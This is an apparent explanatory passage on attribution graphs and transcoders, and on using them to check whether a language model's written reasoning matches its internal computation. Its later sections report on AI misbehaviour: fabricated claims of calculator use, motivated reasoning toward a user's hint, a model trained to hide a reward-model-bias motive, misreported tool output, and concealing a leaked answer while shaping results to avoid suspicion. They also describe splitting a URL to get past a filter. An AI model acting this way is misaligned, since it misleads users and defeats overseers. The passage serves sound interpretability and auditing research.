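A real graph has too many paths to list, but matrix algebra can add them all up. Let A be a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source, containing the shares. The product A² then contains the influence along all two-step paths, A³ along all three-step paths, and so on. The *influence matrix* is their sum:

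B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a last term because edges only run forwards through the network, so no path can loop. In the example, the entry for U in the row for Y is 0.4 in A, 0.3 in A² and 0.7 in B. If the graph has several output nodes, the software averages their rows, weighting each by the probability of its token.

On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the real model's output changed. A feature's total influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

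### Completeness, replacement and path length

Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of features and tokens, as opposed to errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives plain definitions of both:

- **Completeness** is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.
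- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the tokens through features, without starting at an error node.

In the example, the replacement score is 0.7 + 0.225 = 0.925. The completeness score is the weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes. This fraction is 1 for Y and 0.875 for T. With weights of 1 for Y and 0.6 for T, the score is about 0.95.

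Replacement is the stricter score because errors build up along a path. If every node gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 regardless of path length, but only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the influence gets through three steps without an error.

This explains most of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder in Ameisen and colleagues' examples from the 18-layer model, where each set of transcoders had 10 million features. The two scores come from a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", and the path lengths come from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

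| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Path length is the average number of edges between a token and the output, weighted by path strength. In the small example, it is about 1.6. The two kinds of transcoder leave almost the same share of each node's input unexplained, but the per-layer graph has longer paths, so errors can enter at more points. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

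Short paths are easier to read, but they can leave out real steps in the computation. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer graph merges the chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1, which removes repetition. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph has no equivalent. If the underlying model does this too, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

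High scores don't rule out this kind of mistake. In the hand-built network, a cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table that skipped the intermediate step. The transcoder made no reconstruction errors, so its graphs would score 1 on both measures.

A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not always score higher. For the joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. The scores are most useful for comparing transcoders or for spotting prompts on which errors dominate.

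### Pruning

Birardi and Paulo (2025) report in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma 2 2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. The graph can have millions of edges, but a small part of it usually accounts for most of the influence.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes before the edges. They rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 80% of the total influence. They then recompute influence in the smaller graph and score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges up to 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges.

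Dunefsky and colleagues built their earlier transcoder circuits with a greedy search for the most important paths into a feature. Ranking nodes by the influence matrix instead combines the contributions from all paths, so a node can survive pruning because it contributes a little along many of them.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym at four node thresholds to show what is lost by pruning. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors.

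| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning at the default setting leaves a reader with 55 nodes to examine instead of 236, but 30% of the input to those nodes, weighted by influence, comes from errors or from nodes that pruning removed. That share is 13% at the 0.95 threshold. Pruning the graph further, to 27 nodes, raises it to 42%.

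Pruning can remove important parts of the graph. A cause that accounts for a few percent of the output may disappear. Pruning also scores each feature separately, so if the transcoder has split a concept into many weak features, most of them can be removed even if they matter together. Such splitting is common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a concept is absent from a pruned graph, a researcher should look for it in the unpruned one before concluding that the model didn't use it.

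Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, but other groups have largely adopted them. The library's PyPI page lists the same defaults of 0.8 and 0.98, along with a cap of 7,500 feature nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies them to an image generator, and its pruned graphs kept a median of 310 nodes for image targets and 493 for text targets. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps 95% of the edge influence instead of 98%, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* removes every edge below a fixed size. Comparing graph sizes across papers therefore means little unless the settings match.

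A researcher could also get a smaller graph by training sparser transcoders. Shabalin, Piotrowski, Tigges and colleagues found that combining this with pruning works best. They suggest training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the graph to the desired size.

### Labelling features and forming supernodes

The nodes that remain after pruning are still unlabelled. To label a feature, a researcher looks at passages of text where it is strongly active, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers are often the easiest to label, because many respond to a particular word. Many features in late layers are also easy, because they promote a particular output and can be given labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to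 label.

Labels can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, a kind of check that isn't possible for most topics.

Labelling a feature from a single prompt is especially misleading. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that looked like a feature for the verb "is" because it was active on that word in a question about a state capital. When they ran several related prompts, the feature was active on "is", "the" and "as", but only where the next content word was "capital", so they labelled it "say capital".

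Researchers can also guard against seeing what they expect by interpreting features without looking at the text that activates them. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this with nine random features in GPT-2 small, using only the circuits. For one feature, the circuit pointed to a surname followed by a year and a semicolon, as in an academic citation.

A *supernode* is a group of features with the same role on a prompt, treated as one node. In the "DAG" example, three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them. On a prompt about technology, the differences between the three might matter, and merging them could be a mistake.

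The weight of an arrow between two supernodes is also an average. For each feature in the target supernode, the software adds up the shares of its input that come from the source supernode. It then averages these sums, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from within their own supernode.

Grouping features depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it with clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Their simplified diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic. They therefore don't score the diagrams for completeness.

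### Reading the Dallas graph

The best-known finished graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to write "Austin" after the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same within a single forward pass, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

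A reader can trace the graph backward from the output. The "Austin" logit gets much of its input from a "say Austin" supernode. That supernode gets input from two groups, "Texas", which is fed by "Dallas", and "say a capital", which is fed by the word "capital". The model thus makes a two-step inference, identifying the state and then combining it with the request for a capital.

"Texas" and "say a capital" also have direct edges to the output that bypass "say Austin". "Dallas" features have direct positive edges to "Austin" features, which bypass "Texas". So the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut. The small example above has the same shape, with U as Dallas, T as Texas and Y as Austin. In that example, U had more influence on Y directly than through T. In a real graph, a researcher would have to compare the influence along each route to decide which mattered more.

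The labels need to be read with care. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law and government have no obvious bearing on this prompt, where the feature simply represents the state. Another feature, in a late layer, becomes active just before the word "Austin" but makes the model less likely to write it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate confidence, but are unsure of their exact role. A reader who doesn't check the sign of this feature's edge could easily mistake it for another "say Austin" feature.

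The graph describes only this prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a matching graph with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin, which suggests a more general mechanism. Hanna and colleagues also found the intermediate Texas features in Gemma 2 2B, so the two-step route is not unique to Haiku.

The Gemma version shows roughly how much a hand-made summary leaves out. On Neuronpedia, a human-labelled diagram for the Dallas prompt groups 21 features into five supernodes. Counting only the grouped features as explained, Birardi and Paulo calculate its completeness as 0.70 and its replacement score as 0.30. Their automated method groups 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with scores of 0.83 and 0.53.

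However, the larger grouping was not much better at controlling the model. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about 49 other states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model's answer changed to Austin in 40 cases with their own supernodes, 38 with the human-labelled ones and none with random features. A short list of features can therefore identify an important part of the mechanism while leaving most of the influence unexplained.

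Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture on the real model can take longer. These times apply to prompts where the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues found its results satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the published graphs, they also tagged nodes of interest before the final pruning so that those nodes would stay in.

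## Comparing a written step with its graph

An attribution graph explains only one token, so comparing it with a sentence of a written rationale takes two steps. A researcher has to restate the sentence as a prediction about features, then choose a token whose graph could support or contradict that prediction. Lindsey and colleagues made such comparisons for several outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic later used graphs similarly in a pre-release audit of a newer model.

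### From a sentence to a prediction

Take the earlier example of a model that multiplies 17 by 6 with a stray answer key in its prompt, and ends its chain of thought by adding 60 and 42 to get 102. To check that sum, a researcher would go through five steps:

1. **Restate the sentence as a claim about the computation.** "The sum is 102" becomes "the network got 102 by adding the 60 and the 42". Other sentences make claims about causes, such as "I chose B because the professor recommended it".
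2. **Choose the target token.** Here it is the "102" that completes the sum, assuming that the number is a single token.
3. **Write down what each possible computation would look like.** If the claim is true, features for the written 60 and 42 should feed features for addition, which should promote "102". If the network copied the key, features active on the key's 102 should promote the token with no addition in between.
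4. **Trace the token.** This means building the graph, pruning it and labelling what is left.
5. **Compare.** The researcher checks which of the predicted paths appear and how much influence each one carries.

It is best to write the predictions down before tracing, because a researcher can fit more than one explanation to a graph with dozens of loosely labelled nodes.

The more detailed a sentence is, the more a graph can contradict. "60 plus 42 is 102" is consistent with any computation that takes 60 and 42 as inputs, whatever method it uses. "I carried the 1" is a claim about method, so it matches the graph only if something in the graph acts as a carry. "Let me check this carefully" gives a researcher almost nothing to look for.

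Finding a feature for an intermediate result is also not enough, because the feature must contribute to the final answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completed the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9" immediately. When other features indicate that more steps follow, the features for 4 + 5 also feed a computation that uses the 9 to reach 27. Only this second path supports a claim that the model added first and then multiplied.

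The result of a comparison can be mixed, as in the Dallas graph, where a two-step route and a shortcut both contributed. If neither predicted path appears, the result is inconclusive, because the graph may have missed the relevant computation. Their absence is not enough reason to call the sentence unfaithful.

### Which token to trace

A graph for a token inside the chain of thought shows how the model produced that step. A graph for the answer token shows whether the answer draws on the chain. Either graph alone can give the wrong impression, as the multiplication example shows if the model writes "102" at the end of its chain and then again as its answer:

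| Source of "102" in the chain | Source of "102" in the answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The written 60 and 42 | The chain | The rationale is faithful on this step |
| The written 60 and 42 | The answer key | The calculation took place, but the answer did not depend on it |
| The answer key | The chain | The answer depends on the text, but the text misstates where the number came from |

A researcher who traced only the chain would miss the problem in the second row. Tracing only the answer would not reveal the problem in the third row, because the graph would show the answer drawing on the chain, as it would if the chain were faithful.

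The model may also choose a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected it to show improvisation at the end of the line. Altering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

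A researcher should trace back from the token that determines what a written step claims, and check the token positions of the nodes that influenced it. If features for the final answer were active before the first written step and influenced the later steps, that would be a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

When a model writes its explanation after the answer, the words of the explanation cannot have contributed to the answer. The researcher therefore traces the answer token and compares that token's graph with the explanation. A graph for a word in the explanation would only show how the model produced the explanation.

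Automated methods choose the target by rule. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens to get a graph for each sentence.

### A square root and two cosines

The clearest published comparisons come from three maths problems that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. Since 0.64 is 64 hundredths, the answer can be found from the square root of 64. The graph shows that the model computed it this way, which matches its written step.

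The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute, at least not directly. The model gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, which was false because it had none. It could still have done the calculation internally and misdescribed it, but Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

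This verdict rests on finding no sign of the calculation in the graph, and the researchers say they can't rule out computations that their method doesn't capture. For instance, the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0, and the model might have used that fact to favour certain digits. Such a guess would still not be the calculation that the text describes.

In the third problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5. This time the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its chain of thought, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying it by 5 gave 4.

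The graph for the "8" in 0.8 shows a different calculation. Features for the user's 4 combine with features for the number 5, which come both from the problem and from the words "Multiplying this by 5" in the model's own response. These lead to features for dividing by 5, then to a group for 4/5 = 0.8, and finally to features that promote the token "8". The text presents 0.8 as the value of a cosine, but the model obtained it by working backwards from the user's suggested answer, which Lindsey and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

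With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so the written value of 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Someone checking only the number would therefore have missed the fact that the model did not get it from the angle.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, the researchers inhibited each group of features in the real model, though this technique has complications. Inhibiting any group in the path weakened the groups after it. Inhibiting the "say 8" or "4/5 = 0.8" features made responses beginning with "8" less likely, and inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8.

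The second experiment varied the answer the user suggested in both the cosine and square root problems. On the cosine problem, the model's chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested answer. On the square root problem, the model always computed the root of 64 as 8 and ended at the correct answer, although it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

The second experiment is a hint test, and by itself it would have shown that the cosine answer depended on the suggestion. The graph also shows that the suggestion entered the computation at the intermediate value, through a division that does not appear in the written reasoning. This allows a more specific prediction than the hint test does. If the model uses the same division when the suggested answer is 3, it should write a cosine of about 0.6.

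Lindsey and colleagues note that they chose these cases because the method worked on them. They present the cases as proof that such mismatches can be found, not as an estimate of how often they occur. They also note that the problems they gave the model were somewhat artificial, and that they had a clear guess about the result before they traced anything, whereas someone auditing a model for unknown problems would have to decide what to look for.

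The graph also does not show why the model used the suggestion. Features for flattery or for following hints might have directed its attention to the user's 4, but the graph could not include this influence because the attention patterns were frozen. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for signs of unfaithfulness that hold across many prompts and could support automatic classifiers, which other researchers have since tried to build.

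### An explanation given after the answer

In another case, the researchers asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked for a brief explanation of how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

Ameisen and colleagues had already studied this sum in a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=". When Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in the conversation, they found the same set of features. The graph has two paths that run side by side:

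- **The rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
- **The last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model's explanation makes three claims, which fare differently against this graph:

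| What the model wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A partial match: the model looks up the last digit for numbers ending in 6 and 9 |
| Carried the 1 | No counterpart in either path |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A mismatch: the 9 in 95 follows from a rough estimate of the whole sum |

The researchers treat the explanation as simply wrong about the method. Checking each claim separately gives a slightly milder verdict, because the part about the last digits resembles something the network did.

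The lookup feature's label is well supported, so the mismatch with the explanation is unlikely to come from a mistaken label. The same feature is active in quite different texts that require adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

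Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the schoolbook method. It learned to add through weight changes that made its answers more accurate. This training doesn't require the explanation to describe the circuit, so the explanation can be wrong without being deceptive. The graph for 95 doesn't test this account. A graph for a word in the explanation, such as "carried", would be more informative because it could show whether anything from the earlier computation influenced the explanation.

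### A motive the model was trained not to mention

The comparisons so far concern how a model obtained a number, but Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a hidden motive in a model trained by Marks and colleagues. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of *reward models*, which score responses during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It learned to conceal its motive when asked about it, and it also acted on other biases described in the documents, without being trained to.

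A written rationale from this model can be expected to leave out a real cause of its behaviour. To look for that cause, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the model. One feature represented the biases described in the fictional study. When the researchers formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations between a human and an assistant, this feature was active in all of them. Without that format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem.

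A feature that is active in every conversation can't explain a particular response just by being present. The researchers needed graphs to find where the feature had an effect, and they traced three behaviours.

The first was following a poem the user had asked for with a rhyming verse about that poem. The model did this about 85% of the time, although it had never been directly trained to. The researchers traced the word "And", which opened one of these verses. Features for the biases combined with features for poetry to activate features for adding something to a finished text. These features then promoted "And".

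The second behaviour followed a question about top law schools. After listing the schools, the model changed the subject and urged the user either to call 9-1-1 if they saw a crime or to vote. The graph had a similar structure, with features for law in place of those for poetry. Inhibiting the bias features had a large effect in both cases:

| Behaviour | Normal rate | Rate with bias features inhibited |
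|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The normal rate for the verse is lower here than the 85% above, presumably because the two figures come from different measurements. Each rate for the law question comes from 50 samples.

The result for the third behaviour was less clear-cut. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", a bias that Marks and colleagues had trained directly. The path from the bias features to the answer was weak, and stronger paths ran straight to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs. The model had apparently learned to bring up chocolate in any recipe, whether or not the bias features contributed. Yet suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables",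 which shows that even a weak path in a graph can determine the answer. A faithful rationale would have to mention both the hidden motive and the habit.

These graphs can show a cause that the model's training discouraged it from writing down. But the researchers already knew the hidden goal when they searched for the features, and the transcoder's training data included the documents that described that goal.

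### A tool result and a memorised answer

Later comparisons come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the model. The report's graphs use weakly causal crosscoders, another kind of sparse feature dictionary, instead of cross-layer transcoders.

In the first case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491 and didn't mention the conflict. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system prompt said the user couldn't see tool outputs but told the model to report them accurately.

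The model reported that the number came from the tool, which is a claim about cause. When the testers first looked at the model's internal activity, they found features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was lying.

The graph shows two mechanisms competing to determine the number. One uses an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The other, which was stronger, uses an "ends in 91" feature on the user's question, where the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. The claim about the tool was therefore false, but Anthropic concluded that the number came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

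Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first reached the same explanation with a *natural language autoencoder*, which uses one copy of a model to describe an internal activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. For this transcript, the descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and gone back to it. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the misreported number, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then used the attribution graph as a check. As a general workflow, they suggest forming a hypothesis with a convenient method and testing it with a more demanding one.

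The graph is good evidence of where the digits came from but weaker evidence about intent, because the misleading part of the report is the claim that the number came from the tool, and the published graph doesn't explain those words. The conclusion that the model had no plan to deceive depends partly on the absence of deception-related descriptions before the number. Anthropic also notes that the model internally associated the report with deception after writing 491.

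The second case comes from the model's training and shows a behaviour Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". While working on a problem about the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly derived the correct answer, 24, in its chain of thought and then wrote 48. At one point it wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final response, the model derived 24 again and gave 48 as the answer on the next line.

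The model had received higher reward for this error during training because the answer key wrongly listed 48. The graph for "48" led back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. A separate tool that puts activations into words described the problem as a familiar one whose standard answer was 48. The model therefore recalled the answer from the problem statement and did not get it from the derivation.

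A reader could see from the text alone that the derivation and the answer disagreed, so the graph was useful for identifying the source of the wrong number. The chain was also partly accurate, since it described the conflict and was wrong only about the reason. If the model had memorised 24 instead, the written derivation would have looked sound, and a graph might have been the only way to find out that the answer didn't depend on it.

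Anthropic saw this kind of distressed reasoning in some training cases, but not in ordinary pilot use. For each of the two behaviours, the card describes a graph for only one transcript, and it doesn't estimate how often graphs match the model's text.

### Comparing text with internal activity without a graph

Anthropic's later audits also compare what a model writes with its internal activity, but they rely more on tools other than attribution graphs. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists sparse autoencoder features, written descriptions of activations and steering among its recurring methods. Attribution graphs are not on the list, although the researchers sometimes used gradients to estimate which features mattered to an output.

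In one case, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing how it got it. It also widened the confidence interval around the figure to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight".

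In its reasoning, the model wrote that its actions had been unintentional. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the claim that the exposure was an accident. But features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active while it gave this explanation, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while it chose the interval. The evidence therefore doesn't support the model's excuse for what it did after the search.

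By June, Anthropic had automated much of this work. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an AI investigator searched large numbers of suspicious transcripts for places where internal activity was inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning. The investigator mainly used a natural language autoencoder.

In one transcript, Mythos 5 had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. Its visible reasoning described the next step as a check on whether the network was reachable. It then wrote the web address in fragments, which would get the address past the filter. The autoencoder's description of the activity on those fragments was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

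These tools are easier than graphs to apply to many transcripts, but they indicate what the network represents at a token, not what helped produce that token. A network can represent the idea of evading a filter because it is evading one or because the text resembles other texts about evasion. Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can hallucinate, and it treats their output as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept. That association doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

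Researchers can get causal evidence without a graph by moving features from one run of a model to another. Chen, Plaat and van Stein did this with two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, on school-level maths problems. They took a small set of features from runs with a chain of thought and inserted them into runs without one. This made the correct answer significantly more likely in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The result suggests that, at least in the larger model, prompting for a chain of thought changes internal features that affect the answer. Testing whether a particular sentence in the chain accurately describes the computation would still require choosing a token and tracing it.

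## Testing whether the graph describes the real model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which gives the same outputs as the real model on one prompt but may compute them differently. So when a graph doesn't match a written step, the graph could be wrong. If a model writes that it carried a 1 and the graph contains no carry, either the model didn't carry anything or the transcoder missed the carry. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis about the model. They test it with *interventions*, in which they change a feature's activation in the real model and see what else changes.

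### How to intervene on a feature

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call *constrained patching*:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a feature or supernode, a range of layers, and a steering factor M, which will multiply the feature's activation.
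3. At each layer ℓ in the range, compute a new MLP output, y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ). Here y(ℓ) is the recorded output, a is the feature's activation, and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer. Setting M to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses it.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and let the model compute the later layers itself, keeping the recorded attention patterns.
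5. Compare the later features and the output probabilities with those of the normal run.

Holding the outputs fixed within the range avoids counting an effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output partly depends on layer 2's. Changing layer 2 would already alter layer 3, so adding the feature's own change at layer 3 would double the effect. *Iterative patching* instead recomputes the features inside the range, which captures their knock-on effects. But its errors build up, and it tests any particular edge less precisely.

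The researcher also has to decide where the range of layers ends. In the "DAG" graph, features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through later features such as "say DA_", which begin at layer 13. These later features can respond if the range ends just before layer 13, but if it extends past them, the procedure overwrites their response and most of the effect on "DAG" should disappear. Ameisen and colleagues choose the end layer that suppresses the output most, which makes the test more lenient.

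Removing a feature (a factor of 0) is often not enough to change the model's output, so researchers usually multiply its activation by a negative factor. Inhibiting the "say _A" feature with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output "DAG", but a factor of −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism and leave the rest working. However, a transcoder feature never has a negative activation in a normal run, so a large negative factor can put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. An effect that appears only at −5 is therefore weaker evidence than one that appears at 0 or −1.

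### Which results are informative

Constrained patching confirms some edges automatically. Suppose feature A adds 2.0 to the input of feature B. Reversing A's sign then lowers B's input by 4.0, if the patching range runs up to B's layer and the attention patterns stay frozen. This follows from how the edge is calculated, so it would happen even if the graph were wrong about everything else.

The informative results are the knock-on effects. Suppose the graph contains a path from A to B to C to an output token, and the researcher inhibits A over a range that ends before C's layer:

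| Result of inhibiting A | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| B, C and the token's probability all fall | The path is probably real |
| B falls but C does not | The model doesn't use the step from B to C, or something else compensates |
| The token's probability falls but C does not | A matters, but by another route |
| Features outside the path fall just as much | The intervention is too broad to test this path |

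For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The outputs also changed sensibly. Inhibiting "Dallas" led the model to name other state capitals, and inhibiting "say a capital" led it to write something other than a capital.

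They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin", since damaging almost any part of a network can make the right answer less likely. Answering "Sacramento" requires the later steps to use "California" as the graph indicates.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph for 36 + 59 by suppressing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. The path for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the path for the sum's rough size from the path for its last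 digit, but it didn't fully explain how the model picks that digit.

### How well graphs predict the effects

The researchers selected these examples. For a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off every feature in each graph in turn, and measured how the activations of later features changed. They compared the size of each change with the graph's value for the influence of the switched-off feature on the later one. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. It would be 1 if pairs with more influence always showed larger effects, and about 0 if there were no relation.

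A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a good guide to which features matter to which others. But the correlation compares only the sizes of effects, so it doesn't test whether the graph predicts their direction correctly. Direct edges probably also raise the correlation, because the procedure nearly forces them to agree.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested whether edges predict the sign of measured effects in a related kind of graph, whose edges are gradient-based approximations. In every graph, at least 95% of the 40 strongest edges between layers predicted the sign correctly. The sizes of effects were predicted less reliably in longer conversations, as the correlation between edge weights and measured effects fell when conversations grew from two turns to six.

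Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in it and in the real 18-layer model, then compared how the two models' activations shifted. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the shifts was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The replacement model's response was therefore already off by an angle of roughly 37 degrees. The normalised mean squared error was about 0.4, which is what that angle alone would produce if the two shifts were equal in length.

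The discrepancy grows considerably over further layers. The direction of the shift gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the error in size, since in the real model they would adjust to the change. Per-layer transcoders did not solve the problem, because although they had a lower error after one layer, the errors then built up slightly faster in the largest versions.

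The successful case studies are compatible with these results because they test the graph much less strictly. They usually change several features together, check only the direction of the effects, and use the layer range that works best. A confirmed supernode diagram is therefore good evidence for a rough claim, such as "the answer went through Texas", but poor evidence for how much each of six successive steps contributed.

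### Circuits that the model may not use

If a transcoder isn't mechanistically faithful, an accurate rationale can look wrong. On the Copenhagen prompt, for example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in a loop that the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the loop exists in the real model, a researcher using the cross-layer graph could wrongly reject a rationale that describes it. But the per-layer graph could also be wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show which graph to believe.

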